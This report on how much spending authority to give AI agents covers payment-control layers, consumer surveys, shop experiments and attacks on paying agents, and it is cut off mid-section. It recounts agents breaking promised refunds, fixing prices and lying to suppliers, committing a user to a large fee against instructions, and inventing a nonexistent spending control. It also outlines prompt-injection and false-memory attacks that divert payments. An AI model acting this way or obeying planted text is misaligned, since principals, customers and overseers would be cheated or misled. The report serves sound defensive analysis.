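# How much control of money to give an AI agent: research assistants and personal assistants compared

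## How an AI agent comes to spend money

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It plans and takes several steps towards a goal with little supervision. The model produces only text. When it writes a request to use a tool, for example to search a site or run a program, the software around it carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next step. A payment tool is any tool that lets the agent move money, such as a card number, a shop's checkout, a bank login or a cryptocurrency wallet. The principal is the person or organisation whose money the agent spends and on whose behalf it acts. Delegated authority is how much the principal allows the agent to spend, on what, with whom, for how long and with which approvals. Agents can now pay for data and computing, order goods, move money between accounts and hold cryptocurrency, so anyone who sets one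 up has to decide how much authority to give it.

How an AI agent comes to spend money depends largely on its purpose. A research assistant tries to find something out, and spends money only on inputs such as data, computing or experiments. For example, a research assistant writing a report on rents in three cities might discover that the public figures stop two years ago, and buy a $40 dataset from a commercial vendor to fill the gap. A personal assistant runs errands for one person. To order the week's groceries, for example, it reads the shopping list, chooses among brands, pays the supermarket and books a delivery slot.

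A research assistant spends money to help it produce a report. It can often write a slightly worse report without a dataset, or stop and ask for it, so refusing a payment seldom ruins the work. For a personal assistant, the purchase is often the task itself. An agent that isn't allowed to pay for groceries can't finish the errand, and one that asks about every item saves its principal little time. However, the principal usually knows roughly what the groceries should cost and will see what is delivered, whereas the value of a dataset may be hard to judge even after someone has paid for it.

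### From request to settlement

Suppose the research assistant has found its rent data. The model writes a structured request to pay the vendor $40 for the file. This request doesn't move any money itself. A program outside the model checks it against rules that the principal set in advance, such as whether the vendor is on the permitted list, whether $40 is under the ceiling for one purchase, and whether there is budget left this month. If the request passes, the program instructs a payment system to move the money. The vendor releases the file, the software shows the model the receipt, and the model continues with the report.

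*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) sorts these steps into three layers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published the note, which presents its authors' own views. The intent layer contains the model and turns a loose request into a structured proposal. In the note's example, a user tells the agent to buy the latest book on some topic when it comes out on any platform, at the best price, and the agent must work out when and where to look. This layer cannot authorise or execute a payment.

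The authorization layer consists of fixed rules. It accepts a proposal that satisfies all of them, and otherwise rejects it or sends it back to the agent for revision. Several of the controls that matter most sit here:

- A mandate is a signed, machine-readable record of delegated authority that a seller or payment company can check.
- A hard limit is a restriction that the payment system or other software outside the model enforces, and that the model cannot change. A $50 ceiling on a card is a hard limit; a sentence in the agent's instructions asking it to stay under $50 is not.
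- An approval step is a point at which a payment waits until a person accepts or refuses it.

The settlement layer is the card network, bank transfer system or blockchain that carries out the accepted instruction exactly as given.

The case for keeping the layers apart is that the first and last work differently. A language model writes by sampling each next token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give different outputs. Two identical requests for the week's groceries may produce baskets that differ in brand, quantity and total. Developers can reduce the variation with a setting called temperature, which in finance they typically turn very low, but Davidovic and Tourpe point out that this still does not guarantee the same result every time. Settlement, by contrast, follows preset rules, has only two outcomes (paid or not paid) and is legally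 final. A refund after settlement is in effect a second payment, back to the payer, which somebody has to be willing or obliged to make. A payment counts as reversible when an established procedure lets the payer dispute it, cancel it or get a refund.

For Davidovic and Tourpe, the danger is an adaptive system that makes irreversible payments without proper controls. They do not object to probabilistic systems in payments as such; payment companies have used neural networks to score fraud since the 1990s.

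They offer the three layers as a design principle, and not every arrangement follows it. Someone who types a card number into an agent's chat window has no middle layer beyond any checks the card issuer runs. Even a well-built middle layer tests a payment only against the rules someone thought to write. A mandate that permits $150 of groceries from one supermarket also permits $150 of chickpeas. Davidovic and Tourpe call this problem the "instruction gap", in which an account holder grants a broad mandate, the agent makes payments that nobody individually instructed, and the account holder pays for the unexpected ones. Prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction, exposes the same weakness. Fixed rules can't distinguish a planted purchase from a genuine one if it fits the rules.

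Fixed rules can cap the damage. Exposure is the most that a principal can lose before someone notices and stops the agent. It depends on the spending limit, how fast the agent can spend, and how often the principal checks. If the limit is $40 per purchase, with no monthly limit, and the principal reads the statement once a week, the exposure is $40 times the number of purchases the agent can make in a week, which could run to thousands.

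### A ladder of authority

Delegated authority comes in degrees, and six of them cover most of what principals now consider.

1. Advise only. The agent searches, compares and recommends. It has no payment tool, and the person does the buying.
2. Fill a basket. The agent picks the items on the seller's site and stops at the checkout, where the person pays.
3. Pay after approval. The agent has a payment tool, but every payment waits at an approval step.
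4. Pay alone within limits. The agent pays without asking as long as the payment stays inside hard limits. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus is an everyday case: as CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping* describes it, Rufus can track a product's price and complete the purchase when the price hits a prescribed level. Reporters at KSL, a Utah broadcaster, tested an Amazon tool of this sort and confirmed that it could do the buying.
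5. Hold its own funds. The agent controls a balance of its own, most often in a wallet, which is software that holds the keys to cryptocurrency; whoever can use the keys can spend the funds. The balance is usually in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar.
6. Deploy contracts. The agent publishes smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that hold and pay out funds by their own rules. Payments can then continue after the agent has finished its work.

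On the first three rungs, a person approves each purchase. From the fourth rung on, the person approves a rule once, and the agent then makes payments that nobody has reviewed beforehand. Davidovic and Tourpe describe this kind of authorization as "structural" and note that most payment law still expects every payment order to trace back to an authorized instruction from the account holder or a legally recognized agent.

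An agent's rung determines who decides on a purchase, but not how much money is at risk. An agent with $10 in its own wallet can lose far less than an agent on the fourth rung with a $2,000 card limit. An agent that holds its own funds can still have a middle layer, since some wallet software can enforce spending limits, restrict who receives money and require approvals. One agent can also be on several rungs at once, for example buying milk without approval but asking before it buys a television.

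### How far use had gone by late 2026

Most people who shopped with AI in 2026 were on the first rung. The survey that comes closest to the ladder is PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which covered 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Visa Acceptance Solutions, a Visa company with an obvious stake in agents that pay by card, commissioned it, though PYMNTS Intelligence kept editorial control. Willingness fell at each step towards the money:

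| What the consumer would let an agent do | Share |
|---|---|
| Search and compare products | 56% |
| Start a purchase that the consumer approves at the end | 44% |
| Use saved payment credentials | 35% |
| Act with full autonomy | 6% |

The averages combine countries with very different answers. In the United States, 31% said they would never allow autonomous ordering, compared with 12% in Brazil and 9% in the Emirates.

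Pollsters with no payment product to sell found Americans at least as wary. In April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 of them how much they would let a shopping agent spend without their final approval. A majority, 56%, would not let an AI shop for them at all, another 24% wanted to approve every transaction, and only 10% would allow purchases above $25 without approval. Gartner (2026), a research company that advises marketers, surveyed 322 US consumers in January and found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision in any category. That figure was for cheap goods such as household supplies, where 31% would let AI narrow the choices, according to IT-Online's report on the survey. The gap is wide, though the sample is small. *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, by the research firm Forrester, also reports that many consumers accept recommendations and some accept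 a basket that the agent has filled, but the vast majority will not let it complete the payment.

Companies that sell trust in payments report similar caution, and they have a commercial interest in doing so. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that, of 2,065 US consumers Visa surveyed, 72% had used an AI assistant and 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments, while 61% would trust Visa to manage such transactions. The first two figures are consistent with other surveys, but the third is closer to a measure of brand recognition. SEON, which sells fraud prevention, surveyed 2,026 US adults in October. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 68% used an agent at least weekly for some personal task, yet 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details for a purchase they had requested. This discomfort was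 more common among Baby Boomers (65%) than Millennials (34%).

By contrast, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported in August that a survey by Croud, a marketing agency, found that most Americans would trust AI to shop for them. An agency that works for retailers has reason to favor that result, just as a fraud-prevention company has reason to favor the opposite one. "Shop for me" could also mean anything from suggesting products to charging the user's card. The YouGov and Gartner results deserve more weight because neither company gains much from the answer and both distinguished help from control.

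People have not clearly become more willing to let AI manage their money as they have grown familiar with it. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt* draws on 31,447 responses from US consumers over thirteen monthly surveys. Interest in letting AI directly manage one's money fell from 20% in September to November 2025 to 16% in July to September 2026. However, four in ten of those who used AI for money management said it had fully or mostly replaced their earlier approach.

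The impressive figures on AI shopping count visits, so they don't measure how often agents spend money. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that traffic from AI services to US retail sites had risen 91% in a year. Adobe sells retailers the software that measures this traffic. Etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) explains that Adobe counts people who follow a link from an AI service to a shop, and these people may choose and pay for everything themselves. The article adds that automated shopping agents had so far produced far fewer orders than human buyers.

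Surveys that ask people what they have done give better evidence on paying. Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers and so has little reason to understate their use, surveyed more than 2,500 consumers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, Salesforce's Caila Schwartz said that one in five shoppers now began their search in an AI tool, but only about 8% had used an agent to make a purchase. CXM (2026) reported that Radial, an order-fulfilment company, had found a figure of 6% in the spring, although 58% of its respondents said they were open to the idea. All these surveys asked shoppers, so they are evidence about personal assistants and don't show how many organisations let a research assistant buy data.

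People who have tried a personal agent are already setting their own limits on it. newmoney's *Η AI αναμένεται να επηρεάσει αγορές αξίας 75,8 δισ. δολαρίων* (2026) reports that 31% of Salesforce's respondents had tried one, and 19% of those had used it at the payment stage. Only 9% gave it unrestricted access to their financial details, and 36% had set up a separate credit card for the agent alone.

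## What happened when agents were put in charge of money

Few people yet let an agent pay for their shopping, so there is little evidence on how often it goes wrong. The fullest accounts of agents handling money come from shops. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests the safety of AI systems, has put language models in charge of vending machines and then a boutique, and has published many of their mistakes. These agents sell as well as buy, and their customers haggle, so some of their mistakes wouldn't arise when an agent orders groceries or buys a dataset. But they also invented a payment account and promised money in messages, which any agent could do.

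### Project Vend

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. According to the part of the agent's instructions reproduced in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent owned the business, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It ordered goods by email. Unknown to Claudius, the emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler and restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

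The shop lost money. Its net value fell most steeply after Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes, which employees had begun to request as a joke, and priced them below what it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Other customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was staff. Claudius agreed and announced the end of the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

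Anthropic expected better tools and models to fix much of this, and changed both for a second phase, which it described in a later report also titled *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Its stock list showed what it had paid for each item, and it could compare suppliers in a web browser and collect a customer's money before ordering. It also had to follow procedures, such as researching a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Anthropic still gave it no payment interface, so that it had to check with a person before every purchase.

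The business mostly stopped having weekly losses, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the procedures among the changes that helped most. The procedures raised prices and lengthened waits, but made both more realistic.

A second agent, which Anthropic installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic attributed this to the two agents running on the same underlying model and sharing its blind spots. A second agent used as an approval step is likely to have the same problem.

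Andon was meanwhile running machines for other companies too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven of them, with six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff intervened regularly. A person still had to approve each final purchase, which prevented a real loss at least once. Customers had copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and used it to persuade an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody placed the order.

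### A newsroom and a boutique

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had tired of trying to trick Claudius, so the company let reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test the setups from both phases. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000, with one agent running the kiosk and another acting as its chief executive. The agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and the business was soon ruined. Reporters also quickly talked the shopkeeper into giving products away, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). The trial is poor evidence about ordinary trading because the reporters were trying to break the system, but it does show that people with no special access could easily get an agent to spend its principal's money on them.

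Andon's largest experiment, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. An agent called Luna manages it. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna received a budget of $100,000, internet access, a corporate card, and instructions to open a store and turn a profit. Andon signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and formally employs the staff Luna hires. Luna ran at first on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*, and later on newer Claude models.

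Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, has said that Luna has full autonomy apart from the lease, but Moneywise reports that Andon's operations team still approves significant purchases. Luna therefore makes small purchases alone and waits for approval on large ones, which puts it on both the third and fourth rungs of the ladder.

Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months. Its founders thought this unlikely, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported, and Luna had already placed large orders the shop didn't need. After four months the business was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times. In mid-September News Anyway still described it as unprofitable. Four months' rent is $30,000, so if the $62,000 includes rent, nearly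 half of the loss was a cost Luna didn't choose. New shops run by people also often lose money in their first months, and Andon has no human-run shop for comparison.

### A simulated year of trading

Real shops are slow and each one is different, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which every model faces the same task. It gives an agent $500 and a vending machine for one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers on the internet, orders from them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes out of business. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the closing bank balance,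 averaged over five runs.

These were the five best scores in late September 2026:

| Model | Developer | Average closing balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,047 |

The margins of error are about $1,000 to $2,000, so the order below first place is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the results, Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. If that is right, the best model earned about a quarter of what was available. No person played the game to produce the $63,000 figure.

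Under the simulation's instructions, only an agent's closing bank balance counts, and several models, including some of the high scorers, cheated to increase theirs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay it because every dollar mattered. In a version of the simulation where several agents compete, the same model agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water.

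In its successor, Andon had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) run competing vending machines on one street and email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the others, and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Both articles give Claude's winning balance as $11,182. That is also its score on the leaderboard for agents trading alone, so the articles may give the solo result by mistake.

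No real customer lost anything, and a model might behave better when the task doesn't look like a game. Even so, the results are a reason to word tasks carefully. A research assistant told to get a dataset as cheaply as possible would negotiate in its principal's name, and the vendor would hold the principal responsible for any lies it told.

### The Davos sponsorship

The best-known case of a personal assistant committing its user to a large sum happened in January 2026. Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small technology startup in San Francisco, asked his agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, and went to bed. Overnight the agent texted people connected with the event and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. It secured the slot by agreeing to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs,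 about $31,000, though no payment was made.

These details come from *AI agents* (2026), a New York Times article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished. CBS News rounds the fee to $30,000. When Heyneman told the organisers he could not pay it, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend. He therefore seems to have avoided the sponsorship fee, though neither account mentions a formal waiver.

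The agent ran on Tasklet, a service for automating routine work. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. The Times reported that the agent went against its original instructions. Both accounts could be true, since an agent told to get a speaking slot and to avoid paying has to break one instruction if every slot costs money. A person would probably have woken Heyneman up to ask. Lee recommends letting an agent draft any number of emails but send none without approval. He also advises against using agents for shopping for now, advice that carries some weight because he sells them.

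The case doesn't show how often this happens, because errands that go well rarely make the news. The same article describes Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley who lets an agent pay his parking tickets and accepts that it will sometimes make mistakes, as human employees do. A parking ticket has a fixed price and a known payee, whereas the Davos agent had to negotiate both the price and what it would buy.

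### Five ways to fail

Customers mostly just asked for things, and hardly any of these failures needed an attacker to plant text for the agent to read. The mistakes fall into five kinds, and each calls for a different control.

Sometimes the agent misread what its principal wanted. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, yet it treated each customer's request as the real task. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful leads them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The simulated shopkeepers made the opposite mistake and pursued a higher balance at everyone else's expense, although their instructions were much of the reason. A personal assistant could make either mistake. It might accept every extra a hotel offers, or book the cheapest flight despite a nine-hour wait in the middle of the night.

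Agents also lost track of their money and their own rules. One of Andon's agents launched a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, including special orders. By the time a customer asked whether this was viable, the agent had taken orders for goods it estimated would cost about $493,000, against $40 in revenue. It asked Andon for guidance and cancelled the orders. Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it, so one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon prompted Luna to search its memory. This happens partly because a long-running agent produces more text than the model can take in at once, and has to rely on notes that it may not look up. An agent can lose track of a spending rule in the same way, unless software outside the model enforces it.

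Agents also invented facts. For a time Claudius told customers to send their payments to a nonexistent account on Venmo, a payment app. On another machine, an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to use a script that filled an Amazon basket and stopped before the final click, so that the finance team kept control of the card. No such script existed, but when an Andon founder challenged the agent, it supplied a name for the script and a list of its inputs, according to Andon's report. This should worry a principal more than a wrong price, because the agent made up a spending control, and an agent's description of its own limits is not evidence that they exist.

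Some agents committed their principals to pay, or to deliver goods, just by sending a message. Heyneman's agent did so in Davos. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also began negotiating to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. A card limit would not have stopped any of these promises, because no card was involved. Any agent that can send messages in its principal's name therefore has some financial authority, even on the first rung of the ladder.

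The fifth kind, knowingly going beyond what the principal allowed, is the hardest to establish because a model that breaks a rule may have forgotten it. Andon's agents gave discounts that their instructions explicitly forbade, and the business lost the same amount whether they forgot the ban or ignored it. Andon saw no agent resist a shutdown or try to overrule the agent above it during months of operation in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 more clearly acted deliberately when it withheld a refund it had promised a customer, since it remembered the promise and gave a reason for breaking it, but this did not breach a limit set by its principal.

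### Will better models solve this?

Anthropic predicted in its first report that better tools and better models would fix many of Claudius's failures. This has partly come true. The clearest evidence comes from the simulation, where every model faces the same market. The results for OpenAI's models rose from $3,591 with GPT-5.2 to $7,523 with GPT-5.5 and $15,515 with GPT-6 Astra. Andon reports that the best models also work steadily through the whole year and find better prices. An agent from late 2026 is much less likely than Claudius to go bankrupt by mistake.

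The improvement in the real shops is harder to attribute to the models. Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the procedures over the same months, so nobody can separate their effects exactly, but some of the causes are clear. Claudius was less likely to sell below cost once its stock list showed the cost, and payment links reduced the risk of customers not paying. Its quotes became realistic when it had to research them. Discounts fell partly because of stricter prompts and a chief executive's rules, and partly because employees had stopped asking for them. In the MacBook case, the model failed completely, and only the approval step prevented the loss.

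The agents' poor memory and excessive leniency have improved least. Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it finally recommended dismissing the late employee, according to an Andon post in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*. In July, on the newer Claude Fable 5, it recorded that the store had opened 91 minutes late and marked this as no issue. It has approved every request for time off, even when that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Agents also still invent payment accounts. When an employee forgot her credit card and asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money by Venmo, though it had no Venmo account. Claudius had made almost the same mistake more than a year earlier.

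Making an agent more intelligent does little to prevent it from making unwanted commitments by message. A better model might have noticed the onion law, or asked Heyneman before accepting the fee. But an agent that negotiates while its principal sleeps still has to guess how much the principal would pay, and even a better model can guess wrong. A rule that the agent may not accept any price without approval prevents this, with software that holds back the message until the principal approves.

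Misconduct may increase with ability. Claude Opus 5 earned more than Opus 4.6 and, on the published accounts, deceived more people. Two models in two different competitions are too few to show a trend, and GPT-6 Astra's much higher score came from trading alone, where it had no rivals to betray. Still, the money a weak agent loses by giving away cubes shows up on a bank statement, while the $200 a strong agent saves by lying to a supplier only makes the statement look better. A principal who reviews only the spending would never find out about the lie.

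## How outsiders get an agent to pay them

Andon's shopkeeping agents lost money mostly because customers asked them for it. An outsider can also get an agent's money without talking to it, by planting text on a page it will read, inserting a false entry into its stored memory, or using a malicious add-on or stolen credentials. Sellers can use the milder method of shaping their offers to suit the model's tendencies.

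### One stream of text

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of every web page the agent opens as a single sequence of text, and it works out its next step from the whole sequence. Developers can put markers around a web page to show that it is material and not an instruction, but the markers are also text, and the model has only learned to follow them. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to this arrangement, which gives an agent no reliable way to treat the user's words as instructions and a page's words as data. An instruction planted in a page can make an agent with a payment tool send money, whereas an agent that can only write summaries would produce a bad summary.

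Suppose a personal assistant has to book a room in Lisbon for two nights and can spend at most €300. A fraudster has posted a review on the hotel's page. Most of it praises the breakfast, but one paragraph addresses booking software and claims that the hotel now takes deposits through a different account. The fraud needs five steps to succeed, and a safeguard could stop it at each one.

1. The agent's software fetches the page and adds the text to what the model reads. A filter could find the odd paragraph and remove it first.
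2. The model reads the review alongside the principal's request. A model trained against prompt injection may recognise that a guest's review is no place for payment instructions, and carry on with the booking.
3. The model writes a request to pay €120 to the new account. It couldn't do this if the part of the system that reads web pages had no payment tool.
4. The program that checks payments compares the request with the principal's rules. The amount is under €300, so a spending limit lets it through. A list of permitted payees would block it, because the account isn't on the list.
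5. The payment may wait at an approval step. This helps only if the principal sees the real payee. If the screen shows the model's own description, "hotel deposit", most people would accept it.

The settlement layer then pays the fraudster as instructed. ConsumerAffairs reports that lenders including NatWest and Bank of America warn that agents may type card details straight into websites or steer shoppers towards payment methods that protect them less.

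### Planted text in a shop

Wang and colleagues measured how often planted text works in a functioning test shop where no real money moved. Their attackers could write only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could. Two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, did the shopping, each running on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in turn. Between 42% and 69% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the agent and model.

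Attempts to make the agent buy a particular product worked best when the product resembled what the user wanted. They succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser when the product was in the same category, but in only about 30% on both when it wasn't. The successful attacks were also hard to notice for a user who checked only that the errand was done. Someone who asked for headphones would usually receive headphones, though not the pair that an honest comparison would have picked.

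Both models date from 2025 and the researchers tested no defences, so these rates describe older agents with little protection. However, more capable agents won't necessarily be safer. The attack success rate rose from 71% to 97% when the researchers started BrowserUse at the planted text instead of the shop's home page, apparently because the agent had sometimes failed to reach the text on its own.

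Signed mandates don't stop outsiders from manipulating a shopping agent. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) attacked an agent that used Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which has the user sign a record of the request, the basket and the payment. They built the agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. It gave sensible recommendations in ten normal trials. They then hid an instruction in one product's description and ran ten more trials. The agent ranked that product first every time, six times in clear conflict with the user's request.

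In ten further trials, the attacker posed as a user and tried to persuade the agent to reveal other customers' stored data, succeeding twice. Nobody diverted a payment, and the user still had to approve the basket. The test was also small, with one model and one shopping request. But every mandate remained valid, because a signature shows only that the user approved the basket, not how the agent chose its contents.

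### False memories

Many agents keep notes from one conversation to the next, and an attacker who can write in those notes doesn't have to be present when the agent pays. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that trade and transfer cryptocurrency. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million in total.

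The researchers began with ordinary planted text. They connected an agent to the social network X and to a wallet, then replied to one of its posts with a plain request for 0.001 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The agent sent it, first in test currency and then in real money. The researchers stopped this attack by putting markers around replies from X and telling the model to treat the marked text as untrusted.

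The same defence failed against false memories. ElizaOS kept the conversation history for all users and platforms in one database. On the chat service Discord, the researchers sent the agent a message containing an invented exchange, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the entire message. When a user later asked it on X to make a transfer, it retrieved the invented exchange and sent the funds, this time test currency, to the researchers' address. The user had given a proper instruction, and there was no hostile text on the page at the time.

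Patlan and colleagues then built a larger test with 135 tasks, such as transferring tokens, placing trades and voting on proposals. The strongest model they tested almost never obeyed planted text, but 55.1% of attacks using false memories still succeeded against it. The researchers put the false entries in memory beforehand, so this figure doesn't reflect how hard it is for an attacker to get them there. The models were also from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be less likely to act on false entries.

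Telling the agent to ask the user before each transaction did not reliably help, because its memory can contain a false record that the user has already agreed. This is another reason to put the approval step in software outside the model.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on examples that included false memories, which cut the attackers' success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%. They tested this only on single-step tasks, and the training examples were also about blockchain transactions, so the result may not hold for an agent that spends an hour on a varied errand.

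A personal assistant is harder to protect from this attack than a research assistant, because much of its value comes from remembering addresses, preferences and regular payees. A research assistant can often start each report with an empty memory. A sensible compromise is to let a personal assistant remember that the principal likes aisle seats, but keep account numbers in an address book that only the principal can edit.

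### Add-ons and stolen credentials

An attacker who controls software on the agent's computer, or has the agent's passwords, doesn't need to persuade the model. Patlan and colleagues, for example, edited an agent's memory database directly, as a thief with access to its online storage could. The agent then sent them a transfer that the user had correctly addressed to someone else.

A disputed case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards what happened. Jason Weitzman, a technology entrepreneur and former information security director, found hundreds of euros in gift-card purchases that he had not made. According to SFist, citing the television station ABC 7, he traced them to a third-party "skill", an add-on connected to Anthropic's Claude. He believes the add-on read payment information stored on his computer.

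Anthropic said it had found no evidence that Claude had been breached, and attributed the charges to a compromise of Weitzman's device. His bank, Chase, refused his fraud claim, citing transaction records related to Claude and activity from his known internet address. Anthropic also banned his account while he was asking for help. After ABC 7 intervened, Anthropic restored the account and refunded the charges.

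The two accounts overlap. If an add-on on Weitzman's computer read his card details, his device was compromised, as Anthropic said, even though nobody had broken into Claude. The bank's evidence doesn't settle the matter, because an add-on running on his computer would normally have used his internet address. SFist mentions no independent examination of the computer, so the add-on remains Weitzman's unconfirmed explanation.

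In both accounts, other software on the same machine could reach the card details. Even a model that resists every planted instruction would not have protected them. A principal can reduce this risk by installing few add-ons and keeping the main bank card off the computer the agent uses.

### Sellers who write for the model

A seller can profit from an agent's habits without breaking into any system. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues studied these habits in a mock shop that showed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings and badges, then let Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose a product.

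A product's position strongly affected how often the models chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered the chance with all three models.

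The researchers also had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, and told it not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

People also favour products that appear at the top of the page or carry trust badges, and the study had no human shoppers for comparison, so it doesn't show that agents choose worse than people do. But agents that run on the same model share its biases, so a seller who discovers a bias can exploit all of their users at once. The biases can also change without warning. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in the official release. Principals do have some influence, since models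 told to put price first became more sensitive to price and gave the badge less weight.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested dishonest methods in a simulated market where customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors from businesses' agents. Some businesses claimed false awards, invented reviews or spread scare stories about their rivals, and others planted instructions in their descriptions. The planted instructions often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller open models to the dishonest business. None of the methods had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

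Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models most likely to take the first offer they received. Every model in the study preferred the first offer, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. A business could therefore win customers by replying fastest, without having to lie or offer a good price. Software outside the model can counter this fairly easily by collecting offers for a fixed time and then showing them to the model together, in random order. The model may still favour the first offer in the list, but sellers can't control which offer that is.

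### Low rates and cheap attempts

Newer models resist planted text much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, citing Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. That result applies to Anthropic's own software, and another company's browser agent running on the same model may lack its safeguards. On a broader test, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 5, according to TechFeed. Anthropic developed this test with the security company Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes. It covers coding, tool use and operating a screen, and isn't specifically about payments.

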